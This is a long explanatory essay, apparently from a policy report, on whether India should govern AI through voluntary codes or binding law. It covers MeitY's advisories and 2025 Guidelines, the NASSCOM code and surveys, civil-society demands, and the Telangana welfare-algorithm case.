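# Voluntary codes or binding rules for AI in India

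## How India came to rely on voluntary AI rules, and why that is changing

India has no statute devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021 the central government has mostly published principles and advice, invited companies to follow them, and relied on general laws to deal with any harm. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads the policy. Its main document is the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines (the 2025 Guidelines), released on 5 November 2025. Parliament wrote those general laws for other purposes. The Information Technology Act 2000 (IT Act) and the rules under it (IT Rules) set the duties of online platforms, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) covers personal data.

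India's main technology industry body, the National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM), issued a voluntary code for generative AI in June 2023. Digital-rights groups such as the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) want enforceable duties. For years the government saw no need for a separate AI law, but in 2026 it began to change its mind.

### Three kinds of regulation

Under self-regulation, firms choose to adopt principles or standards that no court or regulator can enforce. Under co-regulation, industry and government write or supervise the rules together, with some legal backing. A binding rule is a duty imposed by statute, delegated legislation or a regulator, with a legal penalty or remedy for breach.

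People on both sides of the Indian debate blur these terms. Amlan Mohanty tried to pin down self-regulation in a 2025 paper for the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen experts. He sets five conditions:

- Participation is voluntary. The government may offer incentives, but it may not use legal authority to make a firm join.
- Nobody can enforce the framework in court. A ministry may still issue it under an existing law, for instance as an advisory.
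- Penalties are limited. A firm that breaks its word may lose reputation or its place in an industry body, but it faces no civil or criminal penalty.
- The measures are flexible, so that firms can fit them to their own role and revise them as the technology changes.
- Government and civil society take part, although industry leads.

Voluntary entry, lack of enforcement and limits on penalties separate self-regulation from the other two models. Flexibility and outside participation look more like advice on self-regulating well, because a statute can also be flexible, and a code that a trade body writes alone is still voluntary.

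The category is wide. Mohanty includes the in-house principles of companies such as Google and Infosys, joint pledges such as the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and technical standards. Even a standard issued by a regulator counts, as long as nobody has to follow it.

### Principles, and a bill that never came

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the founding documents in 2021 under the title *Responsible AI*. In February it set out seven principles based on the Constitution: safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. In August it suggested how government, companies and researchers could put them into practice. NITI Aayog cannot make law, and Mohanty groups its principles with the non-binding guidance that companies write for themselves.

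Two years later MeitY seemed ready to go further. In March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for IT, presented plans for a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act. He proposed to define high-risk AI systems in law and to regulate them through quality testing, checks on algorithmic accountability and assessments of their vulnerabilities. (A high-risk system is one whose errors can seriously harm people, for example in welfare, policing, credit or health.)

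The government sent mixed signals even then. Within weeks the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament in a written reply that the government was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. The Digital India Act never reached Parliament. In mid-2026 the IT Act of 2000 was still in force, and *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) said a revamp of it had been "in the works for a while".

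### The March 2024 advisory

MeitY's clearest attempt to control AI models before their release lasted two weeks. A journalist had asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". The answer angered the government, and Chandrasekhar denounced it, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

On 1 March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory to "intermediaries", the IT Act's term for companies that host or carry other people's content, such as social networks. It presented the advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), as a continuation of one from December 2023 on deepfakes, and complained that platforms were neglecting their duties under the IT Rules.

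Under a new requirement, a firm needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India", in the wording quoted by Asia Financial, to offer Indian users an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model. The firm also had to label the model as possibly fallible and show users a "consent popup" warning that its output might be wrong. The ministry wanted metadata in AI-generated content so that investigators could trace it. It also told platforms to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) describes this demand and the permission clause as part of "a rushed foray into AI regulation". Platforms had 15 days to report to the ministry on what they had done, according to the law firm Fox Mandal.

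The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that advisories are not binding under Indian law, though they do show how the government is thinking. But the IT Rules behind the advisory are binding, and an intermediary that fails in its due diligence can lose "safe harbour", the IT Act's protection from liability for what users post. A platform could therefore ignore the permission clause without breaking a law and still worry about its standing with the ministry that wrote it.

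Founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", and Pratik Desai, whose company Kissan AI advises farmers, found it demotivating, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. Startups were particularly worried about the cost of testing.

On 4 March Chandrasekhar clarified on X that only large platforms, not startups, would need permission. The Wire's *Govt now says AI advisory only advisory, not regulatory framework* also reported his argument that permission, labels and user consent were an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. He told critics that platforms already had clear obligations under IT and criminal law. His posts narrowed the demand but did not change the text of the advisory.

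MeitY replaced that text on 15 March. The new advisory dropped the requirements for prior permission and a status report but kept the other obligations, according to Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* explains that platforms still had to keep their AI tools from spreading unlawful content and from permitting bias. The ministry also still required labels on unreliable models and on synthetic text, audio and video.

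In *Analysis*, a law-firm commentary, Tripathy (2024) attributed the revision to public debate. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) charitably interpreted the reversal as evidence of an agile government. The reversal also shows how unclear the meaning of "voluntary" had become. Mohanty counts government advisories as part of India's history of self-regulation, and the 1 March advisory meets his criterion on enforcement. But it does not seem to meet his criterion on voluntary participation, since a firm that needs explicit permission has not opted in.

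### The 2025 Guidelines

The next attempt was slower and relied on persuasion. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser had set up an expert committee, which MeitY convened. In January 2025 the ministry published the committee's draft report for comment. The committee recommended "voluntary commitments" by industry and argued that serious efforts by firms to govern themselves could "significantly enhance trust in the use of AI". Mohanty quotes this line as a sign of official support for self-regulation.

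MeitY appointed a committee in July 2025 to turn this into a framework and told it to draw on existing laws, developments abroad and public feedback. In September, Vaishnaw cited more than 3,000 consultations and said he hoped to launch the framework by the 28th, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). It was launched in November. The Week also reported that the parts needed for citizens' safety could become law over time, while the rest would stay in a framework.

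The committee built the 2025 Guidelines on seven principles, which it called sutras. The government's press office listed them in Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026):

1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People first, which includes meaningful human control of AI systems wherever possible.
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity.
5. Accountability.
6. Understandable by design, so that users and regulators can follow what a system does, as far as this is technically feasible.
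7. Safety, resilience and sustainability.

"Innovation over restraint" comes closest to a rule for deciding hard cases. The committee wrote that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

Most of the practical measures are voluntary. Firms would adopt frameworks for reducing risk, and the government would encourage them with technical standards, audits and incentives. The committee wanted accountability to come from transparency reports, audits and self-certification. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can test new technology with a regulator watching. Mohanty had gone into more detail on incentives, suggesting that the government require firms to follow a voluntary framework if they want public contracts or money from the IndiaAI Mission, its programme for computing power, data and home-grown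 models.

The committee did recommend "mandating" both human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors and complaint procedures that people can use. Because its document is non-binding, a regulator or Parliament would have to impose these requirements. The Press Information Bureau wrote that current voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability and that firms need "meaningful pressure to comply".

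Three bodies would run the system. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would do research, draft standards and testing methods, and give regulators technical guidance. Enforcement would stay with existing bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India and the Data Protection Board, and none of the three would be a new regulator with its own powers.

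The committee did not propose a new law because it concluded that existing law could deal with many of the risks of AI. It had reviewed the Constitution, statutes and rules in fields from data protection and consumer protection to employment and crime. But it saw an "urgent need" to review the gaps, and it proposed targeted amendments on how the law should classify AI systems, who is liable when one causes harm, data protection, and copyright.

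Vaishnaw's reason was more political. When regulation and innovation conflict, he said, "we consciously tilt towards innovation", and in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* he contrasted this with Europe's preference for laws and regulatory bodies. He called India's approach "techno-legal", meaning that technical tools such as deepfake detectors would do part of what other countries leave to statutes. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* reports that he described the Safety Institute in the same terms, as a virtual network of institutions and an alternative to a safety law.

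On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that the framework could rely on existing laws and sector regulators, and that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). Nadkarni (2026), in a later edition of the same column, also reports that the government still preferred existing statutes that December.

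The committee's action plan included new laws, but only in the long term. In the short term, the government would study the gaps and promote voluntary frameworks. It would then amend existing laws in the medium term, before adopting new ones for "emerging risks and capabilities".

### The turn of 2026

The long-term phase began within about eight months. In February 2026 the government was still using existing law, amending the IT Rules to deal with deepfakes. In April it set up the coordinating body the committee had proposed, under a longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group.

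By the end of that month, officials expected the group to seek a "unified legal framework" for AI companies, as Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. The framework would cover developers of large and small language models and of chatbots, and apply to every company offering AI tools in India, whatever its country of origin. One official said it was needed because rules for internet companies do not fit AI, which brings "a different set of challenges". The officials spoke anonymously and described what the group might press for, not a government decision.

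On 11 June, Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law because the world of AI is "very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. He said MeitY was already discussing the law with industry. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*, pointed out that this reversed the position the minister took in a 2023 parliamentary reply. Nadkarni was more cautious and thought the government might include the AI provisions in its long-delayed revision of the IT Act.

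S. Krishnan, the IT Secretary and MeitY's most senior civil servant, took the same position on 3 July at a cybersecurity event in Delhi. "Now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," he said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He argued that new rules under old laws had been adequate for the first problems, including deepfakes and worries about labour, but that newer threats might need more. Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026) also covered his remarks. He would not give a date for a bill because his officials can draft one but do not decide when it appears. Six days later, he said the ministry would begin consulting and drafting.

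On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report, Vaishnaw promised to release, within 30 days, a consultation paper that would form the basis for AI regulation. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists its themes as safety and security, a human-first approach, reskilling, inclusion and limits on harm. The minister called safety "the most important point" and dwelt on deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

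He still used the older language, though, saying that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks. This could describe either co-regulation, with the government supervising what firms do under a statute, or a short law with a large voluntary code attached.

On 23 October he argued more firmly for a law, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for one, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He was less specific than before about timing, and said the consultation paper would come in the "coming weeks". He named banking, insurance, manufacturing and services as sectors that were adopting AI quickly, but set out no draft obligations for them. EconoTimes noted that he did not say why he had changed his position.

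MeitY had not published the paper when the 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the ministry was attributing the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. Until MeitY publishes the paper, the only official text that firms and their critics can debate is the 2025 Guidelines, in which a new law is still a long-term item.

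## The case for voluntary codes

NASSCOM published its code for generative AI in June 2023, more than two years before the 2025 Guidelines. It had consulted technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Its president, Debjani Ghosh, believed the effort was the first of its kind in the world, according to Communications Today's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI use*. NASSCOM also represents foreign companies, and its chairperson at the time, Anant Maheshwari, was president of Microsoft India.

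### What the NASSCOM code asks for

The code covers only generative AI, meaning technology that can create "artefacts such as image, text, audio, video" (quoted in Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*). Many high-risk systems, such as models that score loan applicants, create nothing of this kind and so fall outside the code. Within generative AI, Frontline reported, the code applies to people and organisations of any size, anywhere, who research, develop or use the technology.

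What they should do depends on their role:

- **Researchers** should follow privacy norms and tell the public about the goals, methods, training data and tools of their projects.
- **Developers** should assess risks and keep internal oversight throughout a system's life, from design to use. They should disclose where their data and algorithms come from, respect data protection and intellectual property rules in training, and audit for harmful bias.
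- **Users** should follow the terms of service, and should not spread disinformation or infringe other people's rights.

The duty to disclose has a large exception for proprietary technical details, and commercial developers often treat their training data and model design as trade secrets. Some of the industry figures whom Mohanty interviewed objected even to model cards (short public summaries of a model's purpose, data and limits), saying they might expose intellectual property or create security holes. A June 2023 editorial in Business Standard said the code's disclosures "should be mandatory", but nobody can enforce the code.

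NASSCOM wanted the code to build agreement on what people working with generative AI owe to others, not to serve as operating instructions, and it expected more detailed standards to follow. The technologist Anivar Aravind welcomed the code in Frontline but wanted more attention to how companies deploy their systems, since Indian datasets are limited and the potential for bias is higher. In *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023), MediaNama questioned "how exactly, if at all" anyone would implement it. Press and law-firm accounts of the code describe audits that firms would run on their own data and models, but mention no signatories, no check by NASSCOM on whether firms comply, and no sanction for those that do not.

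### From principles to steps

NASSCOM supplied much of the missing detail in November 2024 with *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India*, written with the law firm Anand and Anand. The playbook has separate guides for generative models, for models that classify or predict, and for applications built on either, so it covers the credit and fraud models that the code left out. Each guide lists risks at four stages of a system's life and suggests what a developer should do about them.

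Bias is a good risk to follow through the stages. Suppose a lender wants a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan.

1. **Conception.** The developer identifies who will use the model, whom it will affect, and how each group could gain or lose. They also describe where the lender will use it, including the local languages and culture, and decide which kinds of error to measure.
2. **Data.** The developer checks that the training data represents those people and places. If rural women hardly appear in the lender's records, this is the point at which someone should notice.
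3. **Development and testing.** The developer runs the model through different scenarios to see whether it treats some groups unfairly. A "red team" deliberately looks for weaknesses. The developer records the results so that internal risk assessors or outside auditors can review them, and makes sure that a human can take over in high-risk uses.
4. **Deployment.** The lender considers releasing the model to a small group first. It then monitors whether performance drifts as the data changes, collects complaints and incident reports, and withdraws the model if it has to.

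This is sensible engineering advice, and a team that followed it would probably catch problems it would otherwise miss. But the developer chooses the measures and decides what result is good enough, and NASSCOM sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups.

The Playbook also advises developers to check whether the law or their users' expectations call for a model's outputs to be explainable, which NASSCOM considers most critical where fundamental rights, life or safety are at stake. Explanations should suit the recipient's technical knowledge. Companies should also have a redress procedure and an internal team to respond to complaints. A rejected loan applicant would thus complain to the company whose model rejected them, and the Playbook offers no appeal outside that company.

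NASSCOM calls the Playbook a voluntary framework and warns developers not to read its suggestions in an "absolute or rigid manner". It also says nobody should use the document to assign responsibility among the companies involved in a system. This flexibility extends to personal data. If someone withdraws consent and the developer finds it technically infeasible to erase their data, NASSCOM says the developer should record the problem for internal assessors or external auditors. A regulator enforcing the DPDP Act would not have to accept that record as an excuse.

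The government was happy with this approach. In the foreword, Abhishek Singh, then an additional secretary at MeitY, called voluntary adherence critical and said it would prepare the industry for "evolving regulations".

### Why supporters prefer codes

Mohanty's 2025 paper is the fullest Indian argument for self-regulation. It draws on policy literature and his interviews with unnamed experts, including a senior official, someone from an Indian industry association and an executive of a multinational technology firm. Readers cannot check what the interviewees said or how he chose them. Mohanty used to run public policy for Google in India, and he discloses that he consults for organisations that could benefit from his findings. He was later a lead author of the 2025 Guidelines, so his paper is a good guide to the thinking behind official policy.

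His interviewees start from the view that a developing country should focus on gaining the benefits of AI, and that strict rules aimed at its potential risks could stifle innovation. Some add that India's cultural diversity calls for solutions suited to local conditions, which industry can devise more flexibly than a legislature.

Voluntary codes appeal partly because they can be issued and revised quickly. NASSCOM issued the code and the Playbook while the Digital India Act was still stalled, and it promised new editions of each as the technology changed. But the government can also move quickly when it does not need Parliament, as when MeitY rewrote its March 2024 advisory in two weeks.

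Supporters also worry about compliance costs for small firms. Startups complained about testing costs when MeitY issued that advisory, and Mohanty wants voluntary frameworks to be simple enough for companies with few staff and little money. A code lets a five-person startup adopt the parts that matter for its product, while a statute might require it to complete the same paperwork as Google. A legislature could avoid this by exempting small firms or scaling duties to company size, so the argument is strongest against a law that treats all firms alike.

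Another argument is based on what Indian companies build. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat says that India concentrates on applications rather than major foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build. If so, much of the risk depends on how a particular product is used, and a law about "AI" in general might miss it. NASSCOM and the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data protection body that NASSCOM set up, made a similar point before the generative AI boom in a submission to the telecom regulator (NASSCOM and DSCI, 2022). They argued that a law should define the application it addresses rather than try to define AI, because developers build AI systems for specific tasks and not as "general-purpose" systems.

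That was in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Indian applications are now built on general-purpose models, the strongest of which come mostly from American or Chinese companies. An Indian developer can test its own chatbot, but it usually cannot inspect the underlying model's training data. The argument still supports regulating uses separately, but it is a weaker reason for leaving model developers to a voluntary Indian code, which they may never adopt.

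Mohanty also thinks the government can learn from self-regulation what to legislate about. Voluntary efforts would produce evidence of how companies behave, where the law has gaps and which harms actually occur. His interviewees disagreed about which systems self-regulation should cover. Some would allow it only for low-risk systems, where mistakes do less damage and companies can refine their methods. Others would extend it to high-risk systems, because companies have more reputation to lose there and regulators could watch for a while before deciding whether to write binding rules. But regulators can learn only from what companies tell them, so a code without reporting gives them very little evidence. Meanwhile, people affected by high-risk systems suffer any harm that results.

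Finally, supporters expect companies to behave better if they think the alternative is a law. Mohanty describes a "tacit understanding" that the government is watching and will impose binding rules if self-regulation fails. This is in slight tension with his own definition, under which firms act "without the threat of legal enforcement", but the two are compatible if the threat is to replace the code rather than enforce it. The threat also has to be credible. It could not have been very credible in December 2025, when the government was telling Parliament that India did not need a separate AI law, but it became much more credible once ministers began to promise one.

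### The conditions Mohanty sets

Mohanty writes that self-regulation is unlikely to work unless the market rewards firms for taking part, and he considers money the most important reward. Besides public contracts and grants, he suggests that venture capital funds work with the government to offer cloud credits to startups that sign up. Companies that disclose information voluntarily could receive guarantees that they will keep their intellectual property rights. Free software tools would help small developers comply. He admits that such incentives are hard to design for a large number of firms, since a startup and a multinational want different things.

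He also wants the government closely involved, in four ways:

- It should start the process. Officials can act as a "forcing function" on companies that like things as they are.
- It should help to draft the codes, because his interviewees thought government-led drafts represented a wider range of views.
- It should mediate between rival interests, such as domestic and foreign firms, so that a few large companies do not take over.
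- It should endorse the result, although some experts told him that any legal mandate would turn this into co-regulation.

The NASSCOM code only partly meets these conditions. Industry led the drafting, and MeitY later endorsed the Playbook. But two years after the code came out, the obvious financial incentive, a link to public procurement, was still only a recommendation in Mohanty's paper.

Since courts cannot enforce a voluntary code, Mohanty lists other ways to put pressure on companies: transparency reports, certification by independent auditors, monitoring by competitors and civil society, and hearings at which regulators or members of Parliament question companies. He thinks it is too early for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that polices its own members. Such bodies have had trouble with the government in online gaming and digital media, and some people see them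 as gatekeepers to the market.

Indian officials want global companies to adapt international principles to local conditions, for example by testing for bias linked to caste, religion and language. Executives replied that this is difficult across many languages, and complained of "commitment fatigue" from signing so many voluntary frameworks. This weakens the argument that codes suit India's diversity, since the companies that would have to do the local work are asking to follow global standards instead.

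Mohanty accepts that voluntary measures have limits, and writes that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI "will likely require binding rules". He saw no need to intervene yet on "superintelligence", because the risks were unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm. The prevailing view among the industry executives he consulted was that India should have two tiers, with self-regulation as the base and specific rules for high-risk uses where existing law leaves a gap.

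### Have companies taken it up?

The best evidence comes from NASSCOM itself, whose head of public policy, Ashish Aggarwal, discussed the code with Lele of Business Standard a month after its release. The article's headline was that firms were coming forward to understand the code. There seems to be no public record of companies reporting on their compliance with it, so surveys have to be used instead.

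NASSCOM's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023) surveyed 535 senior executives in October and November of that year. They rated their own companies' practices on a four-step scale. About 29% chose the top step, "matured" practices and policies, and another 29% said they had taken formal steps. The remaining 41% or so reported only basic awareness or no practices. NASSCOM then asked nine questions based partly on the code, but it did not check the answers against documents or products. It recruited respondents through a public call and at its own events, which probably attracted companies already interested in responsible AI.

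NASSCOM repeated the survey with 574 executives in October and November 2025 and released the results in January 2026. The Free Press Journal's *60% Of Indian Firms Confident In Scaling AI Have Mature Frameworks* called them a "clear improvement from 2023". The figures The Tribune reported are less encouraging when compared with the earlier ones.

| Share reporting mature practices | 2023 | 2025 |
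|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 29% | 30% |
| Large companies | 43% | 46% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 28% | 20% |
| Startups | 19% | 16% |
| Banking, finance and insurance | 38% | 35% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 30% | 31% |
| Healthcare | 21% | 18% |

The improvement was in the middle of the scale. In 2025, 45% said they were putting formal frameworks in place, compared with the 29% who had taken formal steps in 2023. That is a real change if the executives described their companies accurately. But the share with mature practices hardly moved, and it fell among smaller firms. With the same mix of large, medium and small companies as in 2023, the overall share with mature practices in 2025 would have been about 28%. These differences are small, and only 64 medium-sized companies took part in 2023, so the figures do not prove a decline, but they show no sign of a rise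 either.

The results also complicate the argument about small firms. Startups gain most from the freedom to skip requirements, but they are also the least likely to report mature practices. In 2023 their biggest obstacle was a shortage of skilled staff. Across all companies, about 12% named high cost as the main barrier, while 23% named uncertainty about which laws and rules applied. The executives were describing voluntary measures, and a statute could cost more, but many of them might still welcome a clear rule.

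Even among companies that rated themselves "mature" in 2023, only 55% had an internal AI ethics board or committee. In the 2025 survey, 56% of respondents said they had experienced hallucinations, false outputs that a model presents as fact, according to Analytics India Magazine. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) surveyed senior executives over a month and concluded that few Indian companies were matching their spending on AI with security and governance. The firm sells cyber-risk services and has an interest in finding such a gap, but NASSCOM's own figures are consistent with its conclusion.

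### Industry's position in 2026

By 2026 NASSCOM itself was asking for more than principles. In June it held a closed-door meeting with a United Nations human rights project on business and technology. The hosts called for putting AI governance into practice, and participants discussed audits, impact assessments and complaint procedures that people can use (IANS, *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance*, 2026).

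NASSCOM's chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, who also runs the AI company Fractal, went much further in October. He was responding to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which American AI companies promised internal controls and independent audits. He called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient", according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He said India needed binding rules, including on transparency, and cited medicines and aviation as industries where competent regulators had improved safety without stopping innovation. He also wanted to ensure that efforts to prevent catastrophe did not cut Indians off from the most advanced models.

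Velamakanni's position is close to the two tiers that executives had described to Mohanty. But the executives would have reserved binding rules for high-risk uses, whereas he wants a law on transparency, which the 2023 code had left voluntary for developers. He was speaking as chairman, and his remarks are not a draft law endorsed by NASSCOM's members.

Ganesh Gopalan, co-founder of the Indian company Gnani.ai, cares most that foreign frontier models face the same rules as Indian ones, because they compete for the same customers. A voluntary code cannot guarantee this. Soumen Mandal of Counterpoint Research wants an industry commitment that covers testing before release, independent audits, reporting of serious problems and named people responsible for risks. Many of the experts quoted in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) favour a mixture of voluntary and binding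 measures. Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India, is content with the government's direction. He says in INDIA New England News' *IBM India Chief Praises India's Balanced Approach to AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026) that it protects users without discouraging investment.

At the end of October, DSCI published a discussion paper on AI agents, which can act without step-by-step instructions, and asked companies for comments. The paper takes up who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system, a question the Playbook had expressly left open. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a guide to how existing legal doctrines apply when such an agent causes harm.

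## The case for enforceable duties

The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) sees voluntary principles as a helpful start, but says they cannot guarantee anyone's rights unless somebody can enforce them. It made this argument to MeitY in early 2025, when the ministry was consulting on its draft report. It also objected to the consultation itself. MeitY at first allowed only 20 days for comments and took them through an online form, and the documents were in English.

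### What IFF wants

IFF wants AI policy to start from Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution, which guarantee equality, free expression, and life and personal liberty. These articles bind the state whether or not MeitY mentions them, so the demand matters most for private companies. IFF argues that the Supreme Court has already held powerful private actors to account for people's rights. It wants a law that gives people a right to be free from algorithmic discrimination and lets them enforce it directly against companies.

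The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* reprints IFF's critique of the final 2025 Guidelines. IFF read "innovation over restraint" as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are unsure, and feared that people who depend on the state would become its test subjects. It also noted that MeitY would consider making some voluntary measures mandatory only if they proved inadequate over the next 9 to 12 months, a period that ended in November 2026.

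IFF's longest list of demands came in February 2026, in a report written with a Washington think tank, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026). It addresses governments in general and is not a draft Indian bill. Together, the three texts call for these duties:

- Government agencies would publish registers of the algorithms they use in welfare and policing, with impact assessments and summaries of audits. They would also offer a human alternative for essential services.
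- Anyone using AI in decisions about public services, education, housing, jobs or credit would assess the risks regularly, accept outside audits and keep a human in oversight. The people affected could demand an explanation, have a human reassess the decision, or seek the system's recall.
- Developers and users would test for discrimination, including "proxy discrimination", where a system relies on data that stands in for caste or religion.
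- Gig-work platforms would have to open the algorithms that allocate tasks and set pay to scrutiny.
- Police and other state bodies could not use predictive policing, or facial recognition for mass surveillance, at all.

The last item is a ban because IFF and its co-authors doubt that audits could make these tools safe. They cite an ethnographic study of the Delhi police's crime-mapping system. The data fed into it reflected old biases of caste, religion and class, so it sent more police to poor and minority areas. What the police recorded there then reinforced the bias. Delhi's police also bought facial recognition to find missing children, but by 2019 their photo datasets for it included "habitual protesters".

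IFF is vaguer about who would enforce these duties. It complains that the 2025 Guidelines offer no ombudsman or tribunal for algorithmic harms, and that the new governance bodies are under MeitY and have no clear power to halt a harmful system. These complaints imply that IFF wants an independent body set up by statute. But it has not said what penalties that body could impose or who would appoint its members, and in November 2025 it was still working out what form a law should take.

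Some evidence suggests that voluntary promises leave out the people IFF worries about. In a 2024 assessment cited by Tech Policy Press, MIT Technology Review found that companies that had made AI pledges to the White House had done more red-teaming and watermarking, but had largely failed to improve consumer protection or to stop using personal data without consent.

### Costs, definitions and narrower proposals

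IFF would sort systems by risk to address the usual objection that binding duties cost too much. A simple chatbot would then carry far lighter duties than a system that allocates welfare. Dhirubhai Ambani University School of Law and RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* also recommends tiers, to avoid overregulating low-risk uses. Giridhar and Singh, of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, would set standards on transparency, explainability and accuracy for all AI models.

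Tiers would spare most startups, but not a five-person company that scores loan applicants, because that work is high-risk. An outside audit would cost the company proportionately more than it would cost a bank. Public money could pay for such audits, but none of these groups seems to have estimated the cost.

Defining AI is another difficulty. The Internet Governance Project (2025) told MeitY that "AI" is really advanced machine learning, which has been used for 30 years in applications from spam filters to medical diagnosis, and that many of the concerns about it are typical of digital technology in general. If so, amending general laws may work better than passing a single AI act. IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, asked for some targeted changes, such as revising intellectual property law so that trade secrets cannot block transparency, but it did not say that it preferred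 them to a single act.

The best reply to the objection about definitions is to attach the duty to the decision. A law could require the state to give reasons before it stops someone's food ration, whatever software it used, and that wording would not go out of date. This works less well for IFF's other demands, such as a ban on predictive policing, which would have to define the term.

### The ration cards of Telangana

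IFF and its co-authors cite Samagra Vedika, which the state of Telangana uses to check who qualifies for welfare. The fullest account is an Al Jazeera investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

Telangana first built the system in 2016 for the police in Hyderabad, its capital, to profile people of interest, and began testing it in the food programme the same year. To get subsidised grain, a family must have a low income, and no member may own a car, hold a regular job or run a business such as a shop. When an official looks up an applicant, the software searches as many as 30 government databases for the applicant's records. Names and addresses vary between databases, so it uses machine learning to estimate which records match. If a matched record conflicts with one of the rules, the software marks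 the applicant as ineligible. Agreeing with that result is much easier for an official than disagreeing, which requires reasons and evidence.

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. Her family's poverty status entitled her and her husband to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. The state cancelled their ration card in 2016 and took years to decide on the application to renew it. It refused in 2021 because Samagra Vedika had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

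Bee then had to prove that the car was not her husband's. ASEEM, a local non-profit, helped her find the car's registration number and real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but turned her down again, saying her family earned too much. The reporters found that this was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting.

It is harder to say how many families the system wrongly excluded. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but it did not have Samagra Vedika for the first two of those years. S. Q. Masood of ASEEM challenged the cancellations in Telangana's High Court, which dismissed the case. The Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) records the complaint that the state had cancelled 1.9 million cards without giving the holders a hearing. The judges ordered officials to carry out field checks on every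 card cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives, but the order does not mention an algorithm.

The state received about 492,000 applications for a recheck. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. These figures don't establish the reporters' conclusion that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, because people with a good case were probably more likely to apply, and officials may have restored some cards for reasons unrelated to the software. Still, the state had reversed its earlier denials for more than 15,000 families, and it had yet to process about 286,000 applications.

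Telangana's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, defended the system, saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said departments had tested Samagra Vedika and found "very high levels of accuracy". The state had said that the system assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person less than 5% of the time. Outsiders cannot check the system's accuracy. The state refused to release the source code under the Right to Information Act, saying that the software's developer, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit the technology but failed for lack of access. David Nolan, who investigates such systems for the organisation, blamed a "regulatory vacuum" as well as the secrecy.

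According to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), the state was using the same technology to process applications for new cards that January. A new state government had begun handing out cards by July 2025, and South First's *'No bribes, no brokers'* (2025) put the latest batch at more than 560,000. There seems to be no public record of whether Bee received one.

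### What a binding duty would have changed

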